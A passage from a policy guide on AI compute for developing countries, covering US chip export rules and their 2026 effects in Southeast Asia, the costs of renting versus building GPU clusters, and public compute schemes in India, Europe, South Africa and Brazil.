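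That is over 400 times the cost of the larger fine-tuning job above. The assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and agents that work for hours on a task would use far more tokens per person. Cheap training and free models therefore do little for a country whose main expense would be running them at scale, but they help a good deal with a small reserve for essential services. If only 100,000 officials and doctors used the model, the country would need 14 chips by the same calculation.

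### Small AI and the reply to it

The World Bank advises adapting existing AI systems, so it favours "small AI", meaning affordable tools built for one task and fitted to local languages and needs. It says these tools can already help farmers, teachers and health workers where bandwidth and computing power are scarce.

The technical case for small AI is sound. A model with 3 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up 1.5 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary phone. It works without a connection, and the US government cannot switch it off. Small AI is also consistent with the evidence on adoption, in which electricity, skills and suitability for local work matter far more often than model size.

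The French council comes closest to a reply, though it was writing about Europe. It considers it risky to work only on applications and rely on others' foundation models because they are readily available. Events in June 2026 showed that a foreign government can make the best models unavailable overnight. Developing countries could add the economic argument that a technology's owners tend to capture most of the gains, as the World Bank itself warned in 2025. Small tools also need some shared infrastructure once they spread, and the Bank recommends that African countries cooperate regionally to split the high fixed costs.

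The reply is strong for a country that could plausibly develop models, such as France. It is much weaker for one with a few dozen AI engineers, where the money for a frontier project would be diverted from the schools and power lines that small AI needs. The harder cases are in between, such as India, whose firms lag furthest in advanced uses of AI. A crop-disease app on a farmer's phone doesn't help an Indian software company compete with American rivals that have teams of agents. That company needs large models and plenty of inference, but it can rent both as long as foreign suppliers will sell to it.

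## Buying and hosting chips under other countries' export rules

Most advanced AI chips depend on American technology, so a company in São Paulo or Kuala Lumpur may need the US government's permission to buy them, resell them or rent them out. The United States tightened its export rules on 19 November 2026, and within a week Nvidia had reportedly stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. The rules are aimed mainly at China, but operators, universities and governments elsewhere have to follow them too.

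### How American rules reach other countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences for AI chips. Under the foreign direct product rule, American law covers even a chip that TSMC made in Taiwan, wherever it goes, because its makers used American technology. The seller may need a licence to export the chip, the buyer may need one to send it on to another country, and a later owner may need one to transfer it to someone else in the same country.

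The rules also depend on who owns the buyer. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Sales to a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore need a licence. In guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) confirmed that this requirement still applied. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this had become unclear after the government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule.

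Group D:5 has also long included some very poor countries, such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti and South Sudan. A Congolese bank falls under the same restriction as a Chinese technology company, although the US government has little concern about Congolese AI. An adviser should first look up which group their country is in.

### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have brought most of the world under a licensing system. The rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, covered advanced chips and the parameters of some advanced closed models, and sorted countries into three tiers. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that the United States should not "offshore" AI and that the world's AI should run on American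 technology.

| Tier | Who was in it | Terms for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No national cap |
| Middle | Most other countries, including Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa, Poland, Switzerland and the Gulf states | A national cap of about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027, with exceptions |
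| Embargoed | Macau and Group D:5, including China and Russia | Almost no licences |

No country in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia was in the top tier. Ten European Union members were in the top tier and the other seventeen were in the middle tier.

According to JD Supra, for certain transactions even buyers in closely allied countries had to promise not to transfer the chips or rent out computing on them outside the top tier. For shipments above roughly 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive this promise before the chips left. JD Supra's list of top-tier countries leaves out Australia.

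The cap had important exceptions. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. Trusted companies could also apply for a special status, described in Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could get "universal" status, which let them build in many countries but put no more than 7% of their AI compute in any one middle-tier country. Companies from the middle tier could get "national" status, which allowed up to about 320,000 chips in one country by the end of 2027.

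For most poor countries the cap would hardly have mattered. At $35,000 a chip, 50,000 chips cost $1.75 billion, far more than most governments spend on public AI. The cap was a serious limit for Malaysia, India and the Gulf states, which wanted very large data centres. The Semiconductor Industry Association, or SIA (2025), objected in its comments that country quotas would cover mainstream products regardless of how buyers used them.

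### The withdrawal and the deals that followed

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before its main requirements were due to apply. According to Kharon, one reason BIS gave was that the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", which is a version of the fairness objection.

Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents that BIS issued at the same time. They cover chips used to train AI models, signs that a buyer might be diverting chips, and China's own advanced chips. The third matters to a country that wants to avoid American rules by buying from Huawei. BIS warned that such chips may have been made in breach of American export law, in which case a company that uses them risks a penalty too.

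Bilateral deals then replaced quotas. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one. Each approval, measured in H100s, exceeded the old cap for a whole country. A July 2025 executive order also set up a programme, with federal financing, to help American companies sell complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications abroad.

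A deal suits a government that has billions to invest and something Washington wants. Ghana has much less to bargain with than Abu Dhabi. But most African and Latin American countries also gained from the withdrawal, because they again had no cap, and their buyers again needed no licence unless their parent company was in an embargoed country.

Countries in two other groups, D:1 and D:4, do need licences. These groups have long included the Gulf states, Egypt, Pakistan and much of Central Asia. The licence requirement is another obstacle for Kyrgyzstan, the cheapest producer of computing in Lokshin's model.

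### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Under these controls, Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad that they could not buy. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts such rentals and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced.

The new control covers any data centre in the world that provides a "significant volume" of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or Group D:5. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to such a data centre. BIS reviews applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see, are exempt.

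The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The threshold is therefore about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,824). Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 333 of them reach the threshold.

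The threshold applies only to the computing power that restricted customers can use, so a large data centre can stay below it. Suppose an operator in Nairobi has 5,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to a Chinese company. Those 500 chips total 7.9 million TPP, so the new control does not apply. If the operator then rents the same customer another 300 at a linked site in Mombasa, the total rises to 12.7 million and the control applies. Data centres count as linked if they share resources and balance work between them as a single system.

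A cluster of 758 H100s is small by current standards. At 40% of its rated speed, it would take just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. It is more useful for running models, and could serve about five million people on the assumptions used earlier for a national chatbot service. But a high threshold would be easy to evade, because a developer could divide a large order among many data centres. To assemble 75,000 H100s through separate leases of fewer than 758 chips each, a company would need about a hundred providers.

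The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A data centre that was already providing this much computing to restricted companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise it may face export restrictions itself.

BIS also added a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to five countries where it sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The 12 million threshold does not apply to this requirement, so a Brazilian university's supplier may need a licence for even a single server. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if BIS receives the required reports. Amazon can therefore bring H100s to its São Paulo cloud region without a licence, while a Brazilian competitor needs one.

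This works against compute sovereignty in the five countries because supplying domestic operators becomes slower and riskier than supplying American ones. BIS can add other countries to the list. It also warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the American export system.

Buyers and hosts can use the table to see what to check before they sign a contract.

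| What to check | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The chip's TPP and export classification | The A100 and H100 need licences for restricted buyers or destinations. The V100 is too slow to be covered. |
| The destination's country group | Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and the five named countries have their own licence requirements. |
| The buyer's ultimate parent | A subsidiary takes the status of its parent, wherever it operates. |
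| Each customer's ultimate parent, and how much computing it can use | Restricted customers may together exceed 12 million TPP. |
| Links with other data centres | BIS adds up the computing at linked sites. |
| Future customers | A change of customers can create a licence requirement years after delivery. |

Hosts also need to check old contracts. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule contains "significant but contestable" assertions about whether earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely were legal. A host with such a customer should get legal advice even if it plans to end the contract before February.

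### What happened in Southeast Asia

Malaysia had the most to lose from the rule. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators to comply. But Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that his ministry was still asking Washington what the rule required, and planned to notify the country's 117 approved data-centre projects once it had an official answer. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports a call for clearer guidance and more support for companies.

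A week later the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro, which build the servers, told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says it was unclear whether the halt would last only until the companies worked out how to comply. Nvidia did not immediately comment. Brazil was not among the four countries, although the same licence requirement applies to it.

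If the report is right, Nvidia went further than the rule, which requires a licence but does not ban sales. Suppliers often respond to new controls this way. Shipping to the wrong customer risks a penalty, whereas waiting only takes time, and Nvidia has plenty of other buyers. The host country loses more because its buildings and power connections stand idle. A government planning a cluster should therefore allow for delays even when it expects a licence.

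Malaysia also found that it could not enforce the rule by itself. On 1 December Johari told parliament that the authorities lacked proper records of who was buying advanced chips, and asked the United States for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia's existing permit for sending American chips abroad does not solve this, because smugglers do not apply for permits. A mandatory register of imported AI chips and the data centres that hold them, similar to Norway's, would have given the ministry many of these names.

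The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that on the same day the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said Malaysia would accept a condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States. He said it would not accept similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere that invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets. The summary of the BIS rule contains no condition on where Malaysian-made chips may go, so Anwar was presumably describing the wider trade talks.

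By 6 December, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar, had told two ministers to ask chipmakers how the US restrictions would affect them, because tens of thousands of workers could suffer. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) adds that he had raised the matter with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and hoped to discuss it with Indonesia's president. He wanted the members of ASEAN, the regional association, to take a common position to strengthen their case. He said the situation was under control and negotiations were continuing.

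### The security case

BIS argues that access to this much computing lets a rival train and run models that help it develop weapons, spy, attack computer networks or spread disinformation. A developer in Shenzhen can use a rented chip in Johor for the same work as a chip next door. If the United States restricts sales but permits unlimited rental, the restriction mostly determines who earns the rental income.

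There is also evidence that chips physically reach China, including a $3.2 billion gap Juniewicz found between Chinese and Malaysian records of server shipments. The Straits Times reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and Nvidia partner, has come under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips illegally.

A gap in trade records suggests smuggling but doesn't prove it. Two customs offices may classify the same machine differently, or disagree about which country a shipment came from when it passed through several. The gap is also too small to explain Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. At $35,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion gap would cover about 90,000 Blackwell chips, or 180,000 to 270,000 H100-equivalents, even ignoring the cost of the rest of the server. Other routes would have to supply the remainder. The Malaysian figures also aren't evidence about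 Brazil.

Smuggling and renting chips also need separate arguments. Customs data support closer checks on shipments to Malaysia. They don't show how much computing Chinese companies rent there or what they use it for, so the restriction on remote access depends mostly on the argument that renting a chip is as useful as owning one. That argument seems sound for training but weaker for everyday services such as customer support, which have no obvious military use. The exemption for recommender systems is a partial acknowledgment of this weakness.

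### The objection from countries that host chips

Malaysia and Brazil bear much of the burden of this rule but did not help write it. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. The process was unusual even by American standards. According to BIS's press release (BIS, 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

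Defenders of the controls can answer that a state may decide who can buy its sensitive technology. Part of Southeast Asia's boom also came from Chinese companies that could not get the same chips at home, so hosts were earning money from a gap in the controls that the rule closes. And a government that does not know who imports advanced chips into its country is poorly placed to promise that none of the importers are smugglers.

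This answers the complaint that Malaysia lost business from Chinese tenants, but it doesn't explain why a Thai university with no Chinese customers needs a licence while an American company is exempt. The exemption depends on nationality, which is only a rough guide to who diverts chips. Washington's treatment of China makes the complaint stronger. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), BIS decides case by case whether to license exports from the United States to China of chips about as powerful as the H200, but presumes it will refuse licences for Chinese-owned companies in other countries. A Chinese company might therefore find it easier to get these chips in Shanghai than in Johor.

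The best defence of this difference is that officials can attach conditions to a direct sale and know where the chips went, but can do neither when chips are resold through third countries. If visibility is the reason, operators of any nationality should be able to earn the exemption by reporting their chips and customers. The Diffusion Rule offered something like this through its national status for trusted companies.

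The safety of such an exemption would depend on how well BIS could check the reports, and Malaysia's missing records are a reason for doubt. They also give both governments something to trade, since Malaysia wants the names of importers and the United States wants to know who uses the chips. In their comments, due by 19 January, the five countries could offer to register every advanced chip and share the register in return for the exemption that American firms already have. This would be more specific than a general protest, and it would not have to wait for something as ambitious as the G20 agreement on compute that some writers have called for.

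## Choosing whether to rent, build or share compute

A government that wants more compute can rent it from a cloud company, build a national cluster, or share one with other countries. South Africa has examples of all three. In August 2026 three companies announced a commercial AI cloud there with more than 400 Nvidia B300 chips (Moyo, *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work*, 2026). The University of Cape Town (UCT) is building a cluster for African universities. Finland has offered to help South African researchers get time on its LUMI supercomputer (van Rooyen, *A Finnish supercomputer could help close South Africa's AI computing gap*, 2026), but there was still no deal on 1 November (Whitehead, *Finland Offers South African Researchers a Route to Lumi Supercomputer*, 2026).

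Renting takes no money up front. A ministry can start with ten chips for a month, stop when the project ends, and move to newer chips when the cloud company installs them. The company bears the risk that its hardware goes out of date, but the ministry may face higher prices or lose the service. Cloud companies also tend to bill in dollars, so if a currency loses half its value, the rent doubles in local money. *Bridging the new digital divide*, by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, reports that foreign-exchange restrictions limit the use of cloud services in Ethiopia and that devaluation has added to the cost of computing in Nigeria.

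Building a cluster replaces that recurring bill with one large purchase. The cluster keeps running if a foreign company withdraws its service, and local engineers learn how to operate it. But the government pays for the cluster even when nobody is using it.

Sharing a machine divides its fixed costs among the partners, who can put it where power is cheap and reliable. They have to agree on a site and on how to divide the computing hours, and partners other than the host depend on the host's laws and power grid.

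### The cost of an hour on one chip

To compare owning with renting, a ministry needs to know what an hour on one of its own chips would cost:

Cost per chip-hour = (yearly capital + power + staff + upkeep) ÷ (chips × 8,760 hours × share of time in use)

A chip counts as in use whenever somebody's job occupies it, even if the job runs well below the chip's rated speed.

This example assumes that a cluster of 1,000 H100s costs $50 million, based on Amazon's site at New Carlisle, which cost about $50,000 per H100-equivalent including buildings and power equipment. The other figures are also assumptions, which a ministry should replace with its own quotations.

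| Yearly cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $50 million written off over four years | $12.5 million |
| Power | 1.25 megawatts × 8,760 hours × $0.10 per kilowatt-hour | $1.1 million |
| Staff | 10 people at $60,000 | $0.6 million |
| Upkeep | 3% of the purchase price, for repairs, spares and software | $1.5 million |
| Total | | $15.7 million |

At 80% use, the cluster supplies 1,000 chips × 8,760 hours × 0.8 = 7.0 million chip-hours a year, at $2.24 each. At 30% use, it supplies 2.6 million, at $5.97 each. Each chip-hour costs about 2.7 times as much (80 ÷ 30) at the lower use because the yearly bill hardly changes when chips are idle. They draw less power, but power is only 7% of the bill.

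Cloud prices for the same chip vary even more. In mid-October 2026, an index of deals with specialist AI cloud companies stood at $2.74 per H100-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists prices from $1.38 on small marketplaces to over $12 at hyperscalers, with Google charging about $11.06 without a long commitment.

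| Price of a rented H100-hour | Share of time in use at which owning costs the same |
|---|---|
| $2.74 (actual deals) | 65% |
| $3.53 (median advertised price) | 51% |
| $11.06 (Google's list price) | 16% |

The example cluster costs less than the going rate at 80% use. At 30% use it costs far more than the going rate, but still less than a hyperscaler's list price. A government that compares its planned cluster only with list prices will therefore nearly always decide to build. The gap between list prices and the going rate also affects budgets. At $2.74 an hour, the national chatbot service in the earlier example would cost about $34 million a year instead of nearly $150 million.

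The example leaves out interest. If the government borrows the $50 million at 10% and repays it evenly over the four years, interest averages about $2.5 million a year. That raises the cost at 80% use to $2.60, and the cluster must then be in use 76% of the time to match $2.74.

Cost figures for very large data centres are a poor guide to the costs of small ones. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a one-gigawatt site at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, or 2.4% of the purchase price. In the 1,000-chip example, annual running costs are 6.4% of the purchase price, since a small cluster still needs engineers and spare parts. Epoch AI also assumes no sales tax, because most American states exempt data-centre equipment, whereas Ethiopia charges high import taxes on hardware. Taxing a public university's servers only moves money from one public body to another, but the same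 tax raises the real cost for a local cloud company. *Ownership vs Rental*, an interactive calculator with Irish defaults, lets users change all of these inputs. It starts from 800 chips, 65% use and a cloud price of €2.50.

The comparison is different for the newest chips. On 28 November the implied rent was $9.52 an hour for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A B200 has about 2.3 times the computing power of an H100. If it also costs 2.3 times as much to install, a cluster of 1,000 costs about $35 million a year, and owning is cheaper than renting if the chips are in use more than roughly 41% of the time. But for $9.52 a ministry could rent about three and a half H100s for an hour and get more computing power than from one B200. It should probably rent H100s unless its work needs the B200's memory.

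Rents also move quickly. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports, using figures from the data company Silicon Data, that the B200's spot rent rose 28% from May to November 2026, while the price of a two-year contract rose 14%. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a more recent glut, so the rise may already have ended. A tenant can guard against higher rents by signing a longer contract, but an owner has no such protection against lower ones. If the H100's rent fell by half, to $1.37 an hour, the example cluster would cost more than renting even at 100% use, when an hour costs $1.79.

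Most governments don't know how busy a cluster would be. They can find out by renting for a year and counting the chip-hours they use. For the country in the earlier example, which needs 900,000 chip-hours a year, renting would cost about $2.5 million at $2.74 per chip-hour. On its own 1,000-chip cluster, each chip-hour it used would cost about $18.

Sharing a cluster lowers the cost of each hour of use by keeping the cluster busier. If three neighbouring countries each built such a cluster and used it 27% of the time, they would pay more than $6 an hour. If they shared one, use would rise to about 80% and the cost would fall to about $2.24 an hour, not counting faster connections and a joint office to run it.

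### Four public schemes

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, surveyed public compute schemes in China, the EU, France, India, Britain and the United States and interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts for *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024). It found no agreed best practice. The table compares two of those schemes with newer ones in South Africa and Brazil.

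| Scheme | Money | Chips | Users | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's shared GPUs | About $600 million in subsidies | Over 38,000 by late 2025 | Start-ups, universities and companies | Running |
| LUMI, one of the EU's joint supercomputers | About €200 million | 11,912 | Mostly European researchers | Running |
| African Compute Initiative, Cape Town | $4.2 million for infrastructure | Not disclosed | 100 in the first year, 300 by the end of the third | Due by March 2027 |
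| Brazil's AI plan | About 23 billion reais for the whole plan | No total given | – | Plan runs to 2028 |

India pays private companies to supply GPUs at a discount. In late 2025 the government put the average price at about 65 rupees (75 US cents) an hour. The subsidy is roughly $16,000 per chip, less than half the price of a new one, because the companies own the hardware and also collect what users pay. This way the government avoids buying chips that people might not want. The supply is cheap, but the number of chips doesn't show how many hours people use or what they make with them. The government also had to decide how widely to spread the chips, and in 2025 it allotted 4,096 H100s to one start-up, Sarvam AI, to build an Indian language model.

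European governments buy supercomputers together through EuroHPC. The EU paid about half the cost of one of them, LUMI, and Finland and a group of other countries paid the rest. Finnish researchers have used it to train Poro, an open-weight model for Finnish and English, which a small language community could hardly finance alone. Joint buying works less well when politics decides where the machines go. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), finds that current European sites are often neither near centres of AI research nor in places with cheap power. It advises the EU against giving every member state a machine. The advice makes financial sense, but a region following it would have to persuade some members to pay for a cluster in another country.

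The African Compute Initiative is much smaller, at 8.4 million Canadian dollars (about US$6 million) over 36 months, according to *Africa Compute Initiative* by IDRC, its Canadian funder. That total covers access to cloud computing as well as the infrastructure grant.

At $50,000 a chip, the infrastructure grant would pay for about 80 H100s. At 80% use, each of 300 users would get nearly 1,900 chip-hours a year, enough to fine-tune a model of 8 billion parameters five or six times. Renting the same hours for all 300 users would cost about $1.5 million a year at $2.74 per chip-hour, so three years of rent would come close to the grant. Saving money on chips is therefore a fairly weak reason to build in Cape Town.

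UCT's published plans (2026) contain better reasons. The university will hire four technical staff, hold training workshops, and let researchers with unreliable internet prepare a job offline, send it when they have a connection and collect the results later. An ordinary cloud account offers little of this. UCT also has experience running the same software on its ilifu research cloud, which has more than 600 active users. Demand also looks likely, because the university's general cluster already gets more requests than it can meet.

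Brazil's plan has far more money, roughly $4 billion, and includes ambitious upgrades to national supercomputers. But that is what Brazil says it intends to spend on the whole AI plan, and only some of it will buy compute. The American licence requirement for Brazil could also delay deliveries. Ecuador has taken a commercial route. Stanford HAI reports that the country's telecoms company Telconet has installed one of Nvidia's ready-made "AI factories" for local uses such as urban safety.

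### Who may apply, how time is allotted and what support comes with it

Eligibility rules depend on a scheme's purpose. EuroHPC admits organisations from the EU and participating states, reserves half of its capacity for researchers based in the EU, and lets member states decide who uses the rest. India also admits private companies. Some Chinese cities give start-ups vouchers worth 40–50% of the price of computing instead of running machines for them. Vouchers suit countries with several competing cloud companies, because a sole provider can raise its price and keep part of the subsidy.

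Britain and the United States allot computing time mostly on scientific merit, using panels that compare proposals. Panels are good at choosing among large projects, but they are too slow for a start-up that needs eight chips next week, and they tend to favour universities with experience of writing proposals. India relies more on the market and forbids users to resell their time. It needs this rule because anyone who gets an H100 for about a dollar an hour could otherwise rent it out for $2.74.

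In May 2026 the African Compute Initiative held a workshop on how it should allot computing time. *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure* (Thwani, 2026) reports that Georgina Rakotonirainy, a statistician at UCT, warned that fairness can mean equal shares, equal waiting times, equal access for institutions or extra help for underrepresented groups, and that these goals can conflict. Suppose three universities apply for 90,000 chip-hours, one with ten projects, one with four and one with a single project. If the hours are split equally among universities, the single project receives 30,000 hours and each of the ten receives 3,000. Splitting them equally among projects gives each project 6,000 hours, and the university with ten projects receives two-thirds of the total. Both rules are defensible, so the managers should choose a rule before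 the first applications arrive and publish it.

Support can matter as much as chips. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees said that most researchers and start-ups need small groups of GPUs on demand, with suitable software and help using them. Traditional supercomputing centres instead run very large scientific jobs that wait in a queue. Participants at the Cape Town workshop also asked for storage, training and technical staff, and would rather have a system that works reliably from the start than a more complex one.

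Governments can also attach conditions to the use of public compute, most commonly that users publish their research or release their work under a particular licence. Few governments ask for a share of profits, which is reasonable for basic research but less so when a start-up trains a commercial model on public chips. The Ada Lovelace Institute uses the term "value capture" for the risk that private owners keep most of the gain from compute the public paid for.

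### How national clusters fail

Idle chips are the most expensive failure, as the difference between $2.24 and $5.97 shows, and they often result from buying chips before measuring demand. Headline performance figures make this mistake easier. The South African companies behind the B300 cloud expect it to reach 7.2 exaflops, or 7.2 × 10^18 operations a second. Each chip would have to run about 18 times as fast as an H100, which is possible only in very low-precision arithmetic. In the 16-bit format common in training, the same chips would reach roughly one exaflop in total. A ministry should ask for speeds in the format its users need.

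Unreliable power raises the cost of compute more than expensive power does. If diesel generators supplied the example cluster all year at $0.35 per kilowatt-hour, a chip-hour at 80% use would cost $2.63 instead of $2.24. If the cluster had no generators, lost power for eight hours a day and was busy for 80% of the remaining time, a chip-hour would cost $3.36. Even a short outage loses work. If a training job uses all 1,000 chips and saves its progress once an hour, each outage loses about half an hour's work, or 500 chip-hours. Two outages a day would waste about 4% of the cluster's time, plus the time it takes to restart.

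Hardware also loses value while officials are still preparing to use it. Rob Simmonds, who runs systems for ilifu, told the Cape Town workshop that "the largest depreciation in a cluster comes in the first 18 months", so a fast, reliable start matters more than maximum performance. If the example cluster opens six months late, the same $50 million has to pay for three and a half years of work, and the cost at 80% use rises to $2.50. The loss is larger if the chips lose most of their value early. Stanford HAI found that American export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

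After about four years the government has to find the money again to replace the cluster. Donors and ministers like to open new machines, but replacing an old one attracts less attention. To plan safely, the government can set aside about $12.5 million a year for a successor or say openly that the cluster will close. UCT intends to include its machine in the university's regular replacement cycle and may charge industrial partners. Old machines can still be used for teaching. CSIR's *Retired supercomputers power Africa's problem-solver pipeline* describes how the South African research council gave retired servers to students at the University of the Witwatersrand in February 2026.

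Political support can end even sooner. In 2024 a new British government cancelled a planned supercomputer that the Ada Lovelace Institute estimates would have cost about £900 million.

### Exchanging one foreign supplier for another

A cluster can work well and still leave the country dependent on foreign suppliers. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks. The true share is probably higher, because several projects, including Cape Town's, don't disclose their chips. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects name at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026, but it is unclear whether governments are relying less on foreign partners or just disclosing fewer of them.

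Choosing another chip maker often does little to reduce dependence on American companies. A French public system, for example, uses 112 AMD chips in Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers, and both companies are American. Many national model projects also build on American models. Of the 25 that disclose which existing model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama.

A country that builds a data centre to escape American cloud companies still depends on American technology at another layer, as CNAS concludes, but its new suppliers cannot harm it as quickly. A cloud company can close an account within hours, as users of Fable 5 learned in June 2026. Chips that a country already owns normally keep working if their maker stops selling. The country loses repairs, software updates and eventually replacements, but it has months or years to adjust.

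This advantage depends on who operates the machines. Under its 2024 agreement with Microsoft, the Emirati company G42 owns the physical infrastructure, while Microsoft controls operations and provides the cloud service. Tanner and colleagues judge that the UAE gave up control over many security and compliance decisions. Nvidia's AI factories usually have a local operator, often a telecoms company, and Stanford HAI counted them in 25 countries by June 2026. But Nvidia designs the whole system and supplies much of the software, so buyers may struggle to add another maker's chips later.

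### Full sovereignty and managed interdependence

Tanner and colleagues consider it infeasible for almost any country to control every layer of AI, from minerals and chips to models, as some advocates of sovereign AI would recommend. They think China comes closest, and even its chips lag behind Nvidia's. India expects a domestic 7-nanometre processor by 2028, but in 2020 Nvidia was already selling the A100, made with a process of that generation. A poorer country that tried to control every layer would probably spend its money on a few costly projects that it could neither finish nor fully use.

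Tanner and colleagues instead propose "managed interdependence", in which a government accepts that it will rely on others and tries to make that reliance less dangerous. It uses several suppliers, insists on systems that can work with one another, and forms partnerships. For each layer, the government asks the four questions in the table, which gives example answers for a middle-income country that imports its chips.

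| Question | AI chips | Cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Would a disruption hold up everything else? | Yes, when existing chips need replacing | Yes, within hours |
| Can the government improve its position in three to five years? | Very little | Yes, with better contracts and a reserve cluster |
| Are there real alternatives? | Few, and mostly American | Several, though the largest are American or Chinese |
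| Can it reduce its exposure in other ways? | Keep spares and use software that runs on more than one make of chip | Keep its data and an open-weight model on machines it controls |

On these answers, money spent on contracts and a reserve does more good than money spent on designing chips.

India is the report's main example outside the rich countries. It rents compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a domestic company, uses Nvidia's chips, and is exploring others from Google, AMD and Cerebras. Having several suppliers protects it if one raises prices or runs short of stock, but gives much less protection against the American government, which has authority over all of these foreign firms. A country worried mainly about the American government needs at least one supplier outside its control, but has few good options, since even Huawei's chips carry a legal risk under American export rules.

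The report's funding also matters because the donors gain if governments keep buying from abroad. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC give money to Brookings, and several of them also support CEPS. Brookings and CEPS state that donors did not influence the findings, and the case against full sovereignty is strong regardless of funding, because the concentration of chip supply is easy to check. The funding is a better reason to be cautious about the report's confidence that contracts and diversification will be enough, since an order from the American government overrides a contract with an American company.

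A small reserve of chips would address part of that worry at a modest price. Under the earlier assumptions, 14 H100s could run an open-weight model for 100,000 officials and doctors. At $50,000 each, they would cost $700,000. Buying twice as many to cover busy hours and breakdowns would cost $1.4 million, less than a tenth of the annual cost of the 1,000-chip cluster. The government can rent the rest of its compute and switch suppliers when the terms change.

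## Judging international proposals to widen access

Most governments can afford a few rented chips, but the poorest may need someone else to pay even for those. The United Nations, China, aid donors, companies and think tanks have all offered help or proposed ways to provide it. Many of these schemes have clearer aims than funding plans. An adviser should ask who pays for each one, who allocates the computing time, where the chips are, what conditions apply, and what happens when the funding ends.

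### Four tests for a proposal

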